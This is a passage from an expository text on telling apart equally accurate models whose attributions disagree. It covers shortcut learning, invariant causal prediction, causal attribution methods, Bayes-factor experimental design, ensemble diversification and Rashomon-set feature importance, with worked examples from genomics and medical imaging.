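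DeGrave and colleagues trained similar models, which did almost perfectly on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter images until they looked like the other class, and its alterations included the same markers. An attribution to the markers correctly described what the models used, even though the markers are not signs of the disease.

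The fall in accuracy shows that the models relied on something specific to their sources. Steady accuracy would be weaker evidence that a model uses no shortcut because, as DeGrave and colleagues point out, a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. If every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, a model that detects the patient's position will do well everywhere. Testing at a new hospital can separate two basins only if the correlation that one of them depends on doesn't hold there, and someone has to check that it doesn't.

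### Editing the genome

Molecular biologists can change DNA to see what happens, whereas few researchers can change a patient's disease to see how an X-ray changes. Žiga Avsec and colleagues used this advantage in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021). Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each tends to bind at a short pattern of letters called a motif. The researchers trained a network, BPNet, to read a stretch of mouse DNA and predict where four of these proteins bind.

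In one study, researchers used a model's attributions to work out which DNA motifs it relied on when predicting protein binding, and how one motif affected binding at another. Some effects ran mainly in one direction. For example, a motif for the protein Sox2 increased the predicted binding of another protein, Nanog, nearby, while a Nanog motif had much less effect on Sox2. The researchers then mutated motifs in living cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the changes in binding supported the predicted direction.

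This is unusually direct evidence, because the analyst changes the same feature in the computer that a biologist changes in the cell. Reverse causation is also easy to exclude, since a protein doesn't change the DNA sequence by binding to it. The match is looser for gene activity, since blocking one gene in a cell usually changes the activity of others.

The experiment still tested only one explanation, at a few places in the genome. A rival model that made the same predictions for those mutations would also have passed. The result supports what the model implied about the edited motifs, but it is weaker evidence for the model's attributions elsewhere.

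More recent work has shown that a biological model can predict well without using the cause it was built to study. CellAudit (Bensmail, 2026) checks whether an input can enter a model's computation, whether the predictions depend on it, and whether that dependence makes them more accurate. One model it examined was meant to predict how cells respond to chemical compounds. Its predictions stayed the same when one compound was replaced with another, so its attributions could not show what a compound does. A predictor that ignored the compound did equally well.

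### Checking a list of genes against other studies

Testing every gene on a list experimentally is expensive, so researchers often look for support in published work first. Bensmail did this for classifiers that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The top-ranked genes differed between models with a strong penalty on large weights and models with a weak one. She took the 12 genes most characteristic of each group of models and searched for independent studies, giving priority to those that measured proteins instead of gene activity.

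For six of the 24 genes, she found protein-level evidence pointing in one direction. The table shows this evidence alongside her own data, which included 30 collection sites with enough samples of both kinds of tissue. The last column leaves out sites where the difference was small.

| Gene | Penalty in the models that favour it | Protein-level evidence from other studies | Sites where activity is lower / higher in tumours |
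|---|---|---|---|
| HMGCS2 | Strong | Lower in colorectal tumours | 24 / 2 |
| PRAME | Strong | Found in many tumours but few normal tissues | 2 / 20 |
| HOXC11 | Strong | Higher in colon tumours | 1 / 21 |
| TCEAL2 | Strong | Lower in a common kidney cancer | 29 / 0 |
| GGT6 | Strong | Lower in colorectal tumours | 20 / 5 |
| CHGA | Weak | Lower in prostate tumours | 20 / 5 |

All six agree in direction with the data. The evidence for other genes was mixed. CLDN8 was higher in colorectal tumours in one study and lower in another, and TFF2 was lower in stomach cancer but higher in colorectal cancer. Bensmail found no independent evidence for about half of the 24, several of which have no established function.

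Bensmail calls the agreement consistency, not confirmation, and doesn't conclude from five genes against one that the strongly penalised models are right. The comparison is between published studies and the tumour data and doesn't use any model's output, so HMGCS2 would have passed whichever models had ranked it highly. The count also depends on which genes other researchers have chosen to study, because a gene that nobody has examined can't be supported.

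Evidence that a gene is a tumour marker is also evidence of association. A tumour may reduce the activity of HMGCS2 even if HMGCS2 played no part in causing it. One study that Bensmail cites concludes that loss of GGT6 promotes the progression of colorectal cancer. But that finding is about how an existing cancer progresses, while the models predict whether a sample is a tumour. It also can't show whether a model gives GGT6 the right weight relative to the other 999 genes it receives.

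Bensmail reports that ten of the 12 genes that the strongly penalised models favour differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at most sites. Only five of the other 12 did, and several of those differed in opposite directions at different sites, as they might if they identified a type of tissue. This makes the first list more useful for recognising tumours in general, but consistency doesn't separate causes from effects, because an effect of a tumour can be just as consistent from site to site.

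### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Differences between sites can reveal causes if the analyst asks which relations stay the same across sites. Suppose a disease produces fever in 90% of patients, and 10% of people without it have a fever too. At one hospital, half of the patients have the disease. At another, where fewer people have been exposed to its cause, only a tenth do. The share of patients with the disease who have a fever is 90% at both hospitals, but the share of feverish patients who have the disease is 90% at the first and 50% at the second. If we instead predict the disease from exposure to its cause, the relation is the same at both.

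Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a test in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). An analyst needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or periods. She then takes these steps:

1. She lists every set of features that might contain all the direct causes of the outcome, including the empty set.
2. For each set, she tests whether the outcome has the same relation to those features in every environment. She accepts the set if the test finds no difference.
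3. She reports the features that appear in every accepted set.

With $S^*$ for the true set of direct causes and $\alpha$ for the error rate of the tests, the reported set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\ \text{accepted}}S,\qquad P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha$$

At an error rate of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported feature is a real cause, but the method isn't guaranteed to find every real cause. The running example shows why, with an outcome of $2x_1$ plus noise and data from two hospitals.

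| Set of features | $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal at both hospitals, spread of $x_1$ differs | $x_2$ unrelated to $x_1$ at the second hospital, spread of $x_1$ the same | $x_2$ unrelated to $x_1$ at the second hospital, spread of $x_1$ differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| $x_1$ | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| $x_2$ | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Both | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
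| Reported causes | None | None | $x_1$ |

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal at both hospitals, they predict the outcome equally reliably, and the method selects neither. Every accepted set still contains at least one of them, so at least one is probably a cause. In the next column, the features differ, but the outcome has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the empty set is accepted and the method again selects neither feature. The method selects $x_1$, and so contradicts basin B as a description of the world, only when the features differ and the outcome's distribution also differs between hospitals.

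The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The environment affects the outcome only through the measured features.** Hospitals that define the disease differently would violate this.
- **No hidden variable influences both the outcome and the features.** Otherwise the true causes may fail the test themselves.
- **The outcome doesn't determine the environment.** A specialist hospital that receives patients because they already have the diagnosis is not a suitable environment.
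- **The statistical test suits the data.** The original version assumes that the outcome is a linear function of its causes.

If the environments act on the outcome directly, a relation can hold in every environment without being causal, and the method can report false causes with confidence. In the earlier suppressor example, $x_1=z+d$, $x_2=d$ and $y=z$, so neither measurement causes the outcome. Suppose that $z$ varies more at one hospital than at the other, for reasons that neither measurement reflects, while the disturbance $d$ has the same distribution at both. The outcome's distribution then differs between the hospitals, so the empty set fails. Each measurement alone also fails, because its relation to the outcome changes. The two together pass, because $x_1-x_2$ equals $y$ at both hospitals, so the method reports both as causes.

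The number of sets is also a practical obstacle. Twenty features give about a million sets, and 1,000 genes give more than anyone could test, so analysts must first select a few candidate features. If they leave out a true cause, the guarantee no longer applies. Still, the method suits questions about people when experiments on them are not allowed. When its assumptions hold but the environments are too similar, it usually fails by identifying no causes.

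### Attribution methods that begin with a causal graph

Some researchers have tried to get causal answers from the attribution method itself. They give it a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and the method assigns credit backward along the arrows.

The newest example is Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Ordinary integrated gradients moves all the features from the baseline to their actual values as if they were independent. The new method splits the movement of each feature into a part that its causes explain and a remainder. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, it fits a function $s$ that predicts $x_2$ from $x_1$ and calls the remainder $h=x_2-s(x_1)$. With $t$ running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the scores are

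$$\phi_1=\int_0^1\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\,s'(x_1)\Big]\frac{dx_1}{dt}\,dt,\qquad \phi_2=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{dh}{dt}\,dt$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of $x_1$ on the output, and the second is its effect through $x_2$. The two scores still add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

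In the running example, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so $s(x_1)=x_1$ and the remainder is zero. The table shows the scores at (1,1), with a baseline of zero, for three graphs an analyst might supply.

| Graph supplied | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither causes the other | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

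With an arrow between the features, all three models get the same scores, and reversing the arrow reverses the scores. The basins disappear because the scores depend on the graph and not on the models. In model B, $x_1$ even gets full credit, although the model never uses it. Without an arrow, the method reduces to ordinary integrated gradients and the basins return. Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, so the graph would usually influence the scores less than it does here.

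As with causal Shapley values, the graph covers only the relations among the inputs. Adding arrows among them doesn't correct a trained model that misrepresents what drives the outcome, such as one that relies on a hospital's markers.

Michiels and colleagues ran three tests of the method, including two on simulated data. On artificial data with a known causal structure, its rankings matched the true effects about as well as those of causal Shapley values, and took minutes instead of hours to compute. On simulated cells, it was the most accurate method for finding the transcription factors that drove the simulation. In both of these tests, the method had access to the correct causal structure, which researchers rarely know in practice.

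The third test used measurements from cells that biologists had stimulated with interferon-β, a signalling protein. Although only an approximate graph was available, the method ranked the relevant transcription factors higher than integrated gradients or a fast version of SHAP did. This test is the most informative of the three because the correct answer came from a real experiment. But it also favours the method, because biologists already know many of the arrows between transcription factors and the genes they regulate, and the method is designed to move credit up those arrows.

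Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, start from a richer description. Their counterfactual Shapley values explain why an event happened in the world, and they need a structural causal model, which states how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved factors. For a set of features $Z$, they compare the outcome for an actual case $u$ with what it would have been if $Z$ had taken its values from another case $u'$:

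$$\text{NTE}(Z)=Y_{Z(u)}(u)-Y_{Z(u')}(u)$$

They average this effect over the cases that might have served as $u'$, so unusual causes receive more credit than ordinary ones. Shapley's formula then divides the features' combined effect among the individual features. Changing several features together, as well as one at a time, matters when one cause can produce the effect without the other. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, removing only one of them leaves the grass wet.

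This definition gives the answers someone asking about the world would want. In the running example, for a case with both features at 1 and an average of 0, the scores are (2,0) if the outcome depends on $x_1$ and (0,2) if it depends on $x_2$. In the suppressor example, both measurements get zero, because changing a measurement doesn't change the outcome. The scores would be the same whichever of models A, B and C the analyst had trained.

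But to calculate (2,0), she must already have written down that the outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise, which is what she wanted to find out. Lee and colleagues say that structural causal models are almost never identifiable from data, because several models can fit the same observations but predict different effects of interventions. In a test with images of coloured digits, they used interventional data to calculate upper and lower bounds for the scores. Such data narrow the possible answers because they come from changing something. An analyst who has them could also compare the basins' predictions with them directly.

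Methods of this kind are most useful once earlier experiments have established part of the graph. If some arrows remain in doubt, the analyst can compute the scores under every version of the graph she considers plausible. A gene that ranks highly under all of them is a safer candidate for the next experiment than one whose rank depends on a single disputed arrow.

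## Which experiment separates the basins, and how much evidence is enough?

An intervention helps choose between basins only if the basins predict different results for it. In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, the statisticians Box and Hill (1967) considered how to plan experiments that distinguish between mechanisms when theory suggests several for one phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model.

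### Measure where the predictions differ most

Two years earlier, Hunter and Reiner had proposed a simple rule, described in *Robust Discrimination Designs*, for telling two rival models apart. After each round of observations, the experimenter fits both models, finds the setting where their predictions differ most, and takes the next measurement there.

We can apply this to models A, B and C by treating them as hypotheses about the world. Under A, the outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise; under B, it is $2x_2$ plus noise; and under C, it is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise. A's and B's predictions differ by $2(x_1-x_2)$. If an experimenter can set each feature anywhere between 0 and 1, the squared difference is largest at (1,0) and (0,1), where it is 4. It is zero wherever the features are equal, as they are throughout the training data.

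The Bayes factor shows how strongly a result favours one candidate over another. It is the probability of the result according to one candidate, divided by its probability according to the other. If an analyst starts with even odds, the Bayes factor gives her new odds. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $y$ for the result and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the two predictions, the logarithm of the Bayes factor for A over B is

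$$\log \text{BF}=\frac{(y-\mu_B)^2-(y-\mu_A)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If A is right, then $y=\mu_A+e$, where $e$ is the noise. Writing $\delta$ for $\mu_A-\mu_B$, we get

$$\log \text{BF}=\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\delta e}{\sigma^2}$$

The noise averages zero, so the expected log Bayes factor from one observation is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Log Bayes factors add up over independent observations, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the analyst can expect odds of 20 to 1 after about $6\sigma^2/\delta^2$ observations. The table assumes that A is right and $\sigma=1$. In its first two rows, the features are no longer exactly equal, and $x_1-x_2$ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1.

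| Data | Comparison | Expected log Bayes factor per observation | Observations for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | A and B | 0.02 | 150 |
| Ordinary cases | A and C | 0.005 | 600 |
| $x_1$ set to 1, $x_2$ set to 0 | A and B | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1$ set to 1, $x_2$ set to 0 | A and C | 0.5 | 6 |

One well-chosen experiment is thus worth 100 ordinary cases. Doubling the noise would quadruple every number in the last column before rounding.

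These are averages, and unlucky noise can delay the result. After two observations at (1,0), the odds for A over B have reached 20 to 1 about 64% of the time, and after four, about 89%. For a 90% chance of reaching that threshold against C, the analyst needs 17 observations instead of six.

Odds of 20 to 1 leave a chance of about 5% that the leading candidate is wrong. That may be acceptable for choosing which gene to study next, but not for choosing a treatment. A stricter threshold requires few extra observations when the experiment is informative. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about four observations at (1,0), compared with 345 ordinary cases.

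The analyst can also check the odds after every observation and stop once they reach the threshold. If A is right, the probability that the odds will ever favor B by 20 to 1 is at most one in 20, however long she continues. This guarantee assumes that A is exactly right, including its assumptions about noise.

Besides being slow, ordinary cases are a weak test of causation because a formula can predict the outcome perfectly even when none of its features causes it, as in the suppressor example.

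Questions about a trained model are much easier to answer because its output has no noise, so a single run at (1,0) separates A, B and C.

### Planning for more than two candidates

A setting that separates one pair of candidates may not separate another. If both features can only be 0 or 1, a fourth candidate, D, given by $2x_1x_2$, also fits the training data.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
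| (1,0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No number of measurements at (1,0) can separate B from D, and none at (0,1) can separate A from D.

Box and Hill choose the next experiment by how much it should reduce the analyst's uncertainty about which candidate is right. They measure the uncertainty by its entropy, which is highest when all the candidates are equally probable, and look for the setting with the highest upper limit on the expected reduction. With $\pi_i$ for the current probability of candidate $i$, and known, normally distributed noise, this limit is

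$$\sum_{i<j}\pi_i\,\pi_j\,\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Each pair's squared difference is weighted by the product of the two candidates' current probabilities. When A, B, C and D are equally probable, both settings score about 0.69. Suppose a few measurements at (1,0) then come out close to zero, leaving B and D with a probability of 0.45 each and C with 0.10. Another measurement at (1,0) would now score 0.09, compared with 0.90 for one at (0,1).

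Herman Chernoff's sequential procedure is an alternative to this criterion. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) worked through examples with both in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* and found that minor changes improved Chernoff's procedure.

Adjustable constants make the problem harder, because a supporter of B could add one and claim that the outcome is $a+2x_2$. Measurements at (1,0) alone cannot refute this, since $a=2$ fits them. Adding measurements at (0,0) refutes it, because the outcome there averages zero, which would require $a=0$. The design method T-optimality allows for such adjustments by choosing the settings where the rival fits worst even after its constants are refitted. Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, describe it as a big step beyond the rules of the 1960s.

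### When every candidate is wrong

A Bayes factor compares candidates only with one another. If all of them are wrong, one can still win by an enormous margin.

Suppose an analyst is considering A, B and C. She takes cases where both features start at 0 and sets the features to (1,0) in half of them and (0,1) in the other half. The table shows what she would find under each of four possible true processes, all of which fit the training data. In the last one, a hidden variable drives both features and the outcome, so changing the features doesn't affect the outcome.

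| True process | Average outcome at (1,0) | Average outcome at (0,1) | Winner | Winner's error at each setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2 | 0 | A | 0 |
| $2x_2$ | 0 | 2 | B | 0 |
| $3x_1-x_2$ | 3 | −1 | A | 1 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 0 | C | 1 |

In the last row, A is right at (0,1) but wrong by 2 at (1,0), and the reverse is true for B. C is wrong by 1 at each setting, so it has the smallest total squared error. After ten observations at each setting, the expected log Bayes factor for C over either rival is 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. But C attributes the outcome to both features, when neither causes it.

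In the third row, A is wrong, but evidence for A over B accumulates faster than it would if A were right. The expected log Bayes factor at (1,0) is 4 per observation instead of 2, because the results are further from B's prediction than A's prediction is. A large Bayes factor therefore doesn't show that the favored explanation fits the results.

To find out, the analyst has to compare the winner's predictions with the results. With ten observations at each setting and $\sigma=1$, each average has a standard error of 0.32. She could reject the winner if either average is more than two standard errors, or 0.63, from its prediction. She would then reject the false winners in the last two rows about 98% of the time. She would also reject a correct winner about 9% of the time, so she may want to repeat the experiment before giving up on a candidate. Henson, Box and Stewart (1996), in *Discrimination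 and Criticism of Single-Response Models*, likewise developed formulas for both the adequacy and the probability of rival models.

If no candidate passes, the same data may suggest a new one. In the last row, both estimated effects are close to zero, so the analyst might propose that neither feature matters. She should test that proposal on new observations because she chose it to fit the old ones.

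### Finding the disagreements in images and text

We can find the best setting of two features by algebra, but we can't search every possible image, and many of those images would not look like photographs at all. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead look for disagreements on real, unlabelled cases.

Their method, DivDis, has two stages. The first trains one network with several heads, which are separate final layers that each make their own prediction from shared internal features. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

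$$E+\lambda_1 I+\lambda_2 R$$

Here $E$ is the heads' total error on the labelled training data. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled cases, summed over all pairs. $I$ is zero when the predictions of every pair are statistically independent. $R$ keeps a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled cases the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of $I$ and $R$. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head could contradict another on every case while using the same features.

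In the second stage, the method ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top cases, usually 16, and the analyst keeps the head that gets the most right. This is close to Hunter and Reiner's rule, except that the analyst picks from existing cases instead of creating new ones.

In one test, the training photographs always showed waterbirds on water and land birds on land, so a network could learn the background instead of the bird. The table shows accuracy on new photographs with the hardest combination of bird and background.

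| Method | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two independently trained networks, combined | 34.8% |
| The better of two such networks, chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels hardly helped with the independently trained networks, probably because both relied on the background. If the pipeline always learns the same shortcut, every basin being compared may be wrong. A method like DivDis can supply candidates that ordinary retraining would not reach.

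Lee and colleagues also calculate how many randomly chosen labels are enough. With $N$ heads, a gap of $\Delta$ between the error rates of the best two, and an acceptable failure probability of $\alpha$, the number is

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\alpha)}{\Delta^2}$$

For two heads and a failure probability of 5%, this gives about 35 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points, but almost 900 if they differ by 10. Fewer labels are needed if we choose cases where the heads disagree. In a task that paired handwritten digits with pictures of cars and trucks, one label was enough.

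The gains were smaller on medical data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a model can learn to detect the drain. Lee and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a patient who had the disease but no drain above a patient without the disease. The rate rose from 71.7% with ordinary training to 73.7% with DivDis.

A label also provides less information than an experiment because it records only the outcome of a case as it occurred. It can show which head predicts better, but not what would happen if someone changed a feature.

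### Can diverse training find the right candidate?

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposed a similar method, D-BAT, which trains models one after another and pushes each to disagree with the earlier ones. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods. It scored each method by its best candidate, so any failure had to come from the candidates rather than from choosing the wrong one.

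The accuracy of both methods depended on how often the shortcut failed in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut always failed, and DivDis when it failed half the time. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. This is a problem in practice because an analyst cannot easily know the failure rate without labels.

The design of the network also mattered. In one two-class task, a simple fully connected network reached 89% with D-BAT and a convolutional network reached 57%. With different unlabelled data, the fully connected network reached 55% and the convolutional network 77%. Training up to five candidates instead of two brought no meaningful improvement.

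Benoit and colleagues also prove that a diverse set of candidates need not include a correct one. Suppose there are two new cases, both with the correct label 1, and three candidates that label them (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). The set is diverse because no two candidates agree on more than one case. But no candidate labels both cases correctly, so choosing among them cannot produce the correct answer, (1,1).

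Later methods relax some of the requirements. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) does not need a separate set of unlabelled data. Scimeca et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, use an image generator to create pictures with new combinations of features and train models to disagree on them. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the case where a shortcut is present in every training example, and stress that the training data then leave the correct rule underspecified. In the task with digits and vehicles, a rule about digits fits the training data as well as a rule about vehicles, and the vehicle rule is correct only because the researchers intended it.

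*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that adjust themselves to new, unlabelled images by making their predictions more confident. Five runs of an existing method ended with nearly the same confidence score, between 0.241 and 0.249 (lower is more confident), but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the most confident run had the second-lowest accuracy. Rather than choose one version of the network, Shamsi and colleagues keep several and combine their predictions, which improved accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. This is sensible when only the prediction matters, but it doesn't help someone who needs an explanation, because the combined prediction may come from several mechanisms.

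### Choosing without a new experiment

When an experiment is impossible or too expensive, analysts choose between explanations on other grounds. Some of these grounds provide evidence, but each can lead analysts to the wrong basin.

**How often training reaches a basin** depends on the pipeline's settings, which an analyst can change without learning anything about tumours. Bensmail simulated 350 analysts who each trained tumour classifiers over a range of penalty strengths and averaged the explanations. The centre of the range largely determined which model the resulting gene list most resembled, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The gene HMGCS2, which independent protein studies link to colorectal tumours, was among the top 50 genes of strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data, but it appeared in none of 50 simulated reports from a conventional penalty range.

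**Accuracy on shifted data** shows whether the relation a model uses survives a particular change, such as a move to another hospital. It cannot separate the candidates if the shortcut also survives. An average can also hide the cases that matter. If the shortcut fails in 5% of the new cases, a model that is right 90% of the time everywhere has the same average as one that is right in 92% of ordinary cases but only 52% of those where the shortcut fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happens in standard tests. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually look better on shifted data too, but that pattern broke down in coherent subsets of the shifted data. The analyst should therefore compare accuracy on the cases where the candidates disagree.

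A relation that holds in every environment is better evidence of a cause than one that holds in a single dataset. The results for invariant causal prediction showed that the method may identify nothing if the environments are too similar, and may report false causes if the environments affect the outcome directly.

**Simplicity.** Box (1979) argued that scientists need simple models, but there are several ways to measure simplicity. A and B use fewer features than C, but C has a smaller sum of squared weights (2, compared with 4 for each of the others). Neither measure distinguishes A from B. Simplicity can also favour a shortcut. In the task with digits and vehicles, the digits are easier to learn, and models trained in the ordinary way did no better than chance at recognising the vehicles when the usual pairing no longer held.

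**Agreement across model classes.** If very different algorithms give high scores to the same genes, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm. Bensmail found partial agreement. Models that combine many decision trees converged on one explanation, which included most of the genes specific to strongly penalised linear models. Most of her neural networks also agreed with one another, but a minority gave scores with the opposite signs. Even complete agreement could not rule out a flaw in the data, because every capable algorithm can learn to use the same flaw, such as letters printed on an X-ray that reveal the diagnosis.

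**Expert plausibility.** An expert's judgement is useful when it rests on evidence outside the training data. It is least reliable for new discoveries, where the true explanation may look less familiar than a false one. The analyst can allow for this by stating the expert's opinion as odds before the experiment. If the expert favours A over B by 4 to 1, reaching 20 to 1 takes a Bayes factor of 5 for A and 80 for B. A mistaken expert would therefore raise the expected number of observations only from two to three at (1,0), but by about 70 with ordinary cases.

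### Do explanatory virtues point to the truth?

Philosophers of science have long discussed which qualities make one theory better than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this work to accounts of what happens inside neural networks. They were partly responding to the dispute over matrices and cosets in networks that multiply permutations. They collect qualities from four philosophical traditions and argue that, other things being equal, an account that has more of them is more likely to be true. They consider three of these qualities most important for choosing between accounts:

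- **Simplicity.** They distinguish the number of things an account assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These can rank accounts differently, and they regard the choice of measure as an open question.
- **Fruitfulness.** This is the probability an account gives to data that were not available when someone proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary.** No small change to the account should give a better balance of accuracy and simplicity.

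If we extend these qualities to claims about the world, only fruitfulness can separate A from B. Both claims fit the training data and use one feature. Moving a little weight to the other feature would complicate either claim without improving its fit, so both are equally hard to vary. The ratio of A's fruitfulness to B's is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the new data according to A divided by their probability according to B. New data from the same source, where the two features are equal, would leave this ratio at 1, so separating the claims requires an experiment that makes the features differ.

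The other virtues still help us decide which accounts to test. Testing an account that makes no precise predictions, or that its supporters can adjust to fit any result, would waste the experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that a plausible account can be a complete confabulation, with no counterpart inside the network.

Their claim that these virtues indicate truth relies largely on earlier philosophical arguments. Researchers could test it on networks with known mechanisms by counting how often the account with more virtues is true. Until they do, it seems safer to treat virtues other than fruitfulness as weak evidence that a few informative observations can outweigh.

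### A protocol for deciding

To choose between basins, an analyst can take the following steps. The order matters because she should make the first four decisions before seeing any results.

1. Name the target. She decides whether the claim is about one trained model or about the world, and states it as a prediction, such as "raising $x_1$ by one while $x_2$ stays fixed raises the outcome by 2".
2. Check that the basins exist. Running the clustering program on artificial attributions that contain no groups shows whether it would find equally clear ones there, and the cross-prediction test shows whether the models in different basins respond differently to changed inputs.
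3. Write down where the basins disagree. For each intervention she could carry out, she lists every basin's prediction and the expected noise, then chooses the settings with the largest squared differences relative to the noise. She should also include a candidate in which none of the features matters. If no feasible intervention separates the basins, she can stop without spending anything on an experiment.
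4. Fix the threshold. She records the starting odds, the odds she will require, the largest number of observations she can afford, and how far the results may lie from the winner's predictions. The required odds should be higher when a mistake would be costly.
5. Intervene. She assigns the settings at random and changes the features in both directions, since (1,0) alone can mislead. She also measures the features afterwards, because a drug or a gene edit may have changed more than she intended.
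6. Apply the threshold. A basin wins only if it reaches the required odds against every rival and its predictions also fit the results. If no candidate reaches the odds, the verdict is "not separated". If one does but its predictions fail, the verdict is "none of these", and any new candidate that the data suggest needs an experiment of its own.

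## What should be reported when the basins cannot be told apart?

When an experiment ends with the verdict "not separated", or nobody can run one, reporting a single attribution would hide the fact that other models fit equally well. A scientist looking for causes needs to see the rival explanations, but an applicant whom a bank has rejected needs to know how the bank's model reached its decision.

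### Summarising all the good models

One option is to report a range. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, first measure how much a model $f$ relies on one feature. They scramble the feature by giving each case the value from another random case, then divide the model's new error by its original error:

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

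A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the error. The reported range runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the good models in a chosen class.

In the running example, suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise each have variance 1, and the class contains all linear models without negative weights. The good models are A, B and every mixture of the two. With squared error, a model with weight $w_1$ on $x_1$ has a reliance of $1+2w_1^2$, which is 9 for A, 3 for C and 1 for B. The analyst would report a range of 1 to 9 for $x_1$, and the same for $x_2$.

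These ranges correctly show that an accurate model can ignore either feature, but they don't show that it needs at least one of them. They would also look the same whether the good models formed two groups or were evenly spread. If the class allowed negative weights, the range would have no upper limit. For example, the model $3x_1-x_2$ has a reliance of 19.

Fisher and colleagues hope that some good model relies on a feature as much as the real process does, so that the range includes the true value. In the suppressor example, every good linear model relies on $x_2$ although it has no effect on the outcome, so the range excludes the true value. A narrow range is therefore not evidence that a feature is a cause.

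A range is more useful when the model of interest is secret. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They calculated how much a model could rely on race, sex or stand-ins for them while still reproducing the COMPAS scores fairly accurately, and concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders cannot check.

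Ranges can also be unstable. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times. The number of good models varied from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no importance, so a good model could ignore it. In another, the range was 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on that feature.

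They therefore report a distribution. For each resample $b$, they find the set of good models $R_b$ and calculate the share in which the importance $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ is at most $k$. They then average the shares over all $B$ resamples:

$$\widehat{RID}_j(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f\in R_b:\phi_j(f)\le k\}|}{|R_b|}$$

Every resample counts equally, however many good models it has. If 9 of 10 good models rely on $x_1$ in one resample and 100 of 1,000 do in another, the reported share is 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. Pooling the models would give 11%.

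Such a share depends on how the analyst counts models, so it isn't the probability that a feature matters in the world. For models with continuous weights, the method measures the volume they occupy in parameter space. Among the mixtures of A and B, a quarter have a weight above 1.5 on $x_1$. If a programmer writes each weight as the square of another number to keep it from becoming negative, the share rises to a third, although the models are the same.

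Donnelly and colleagues connect the distribution to the real process by assuming that models with errors similar to those of the process also give features similar importance. Model B violates this assumption. The method can still suggest candidates for experiments. Donnelly and colleagues used it to identify LINC00486, a gene that nobody had studied in connection with HIV.

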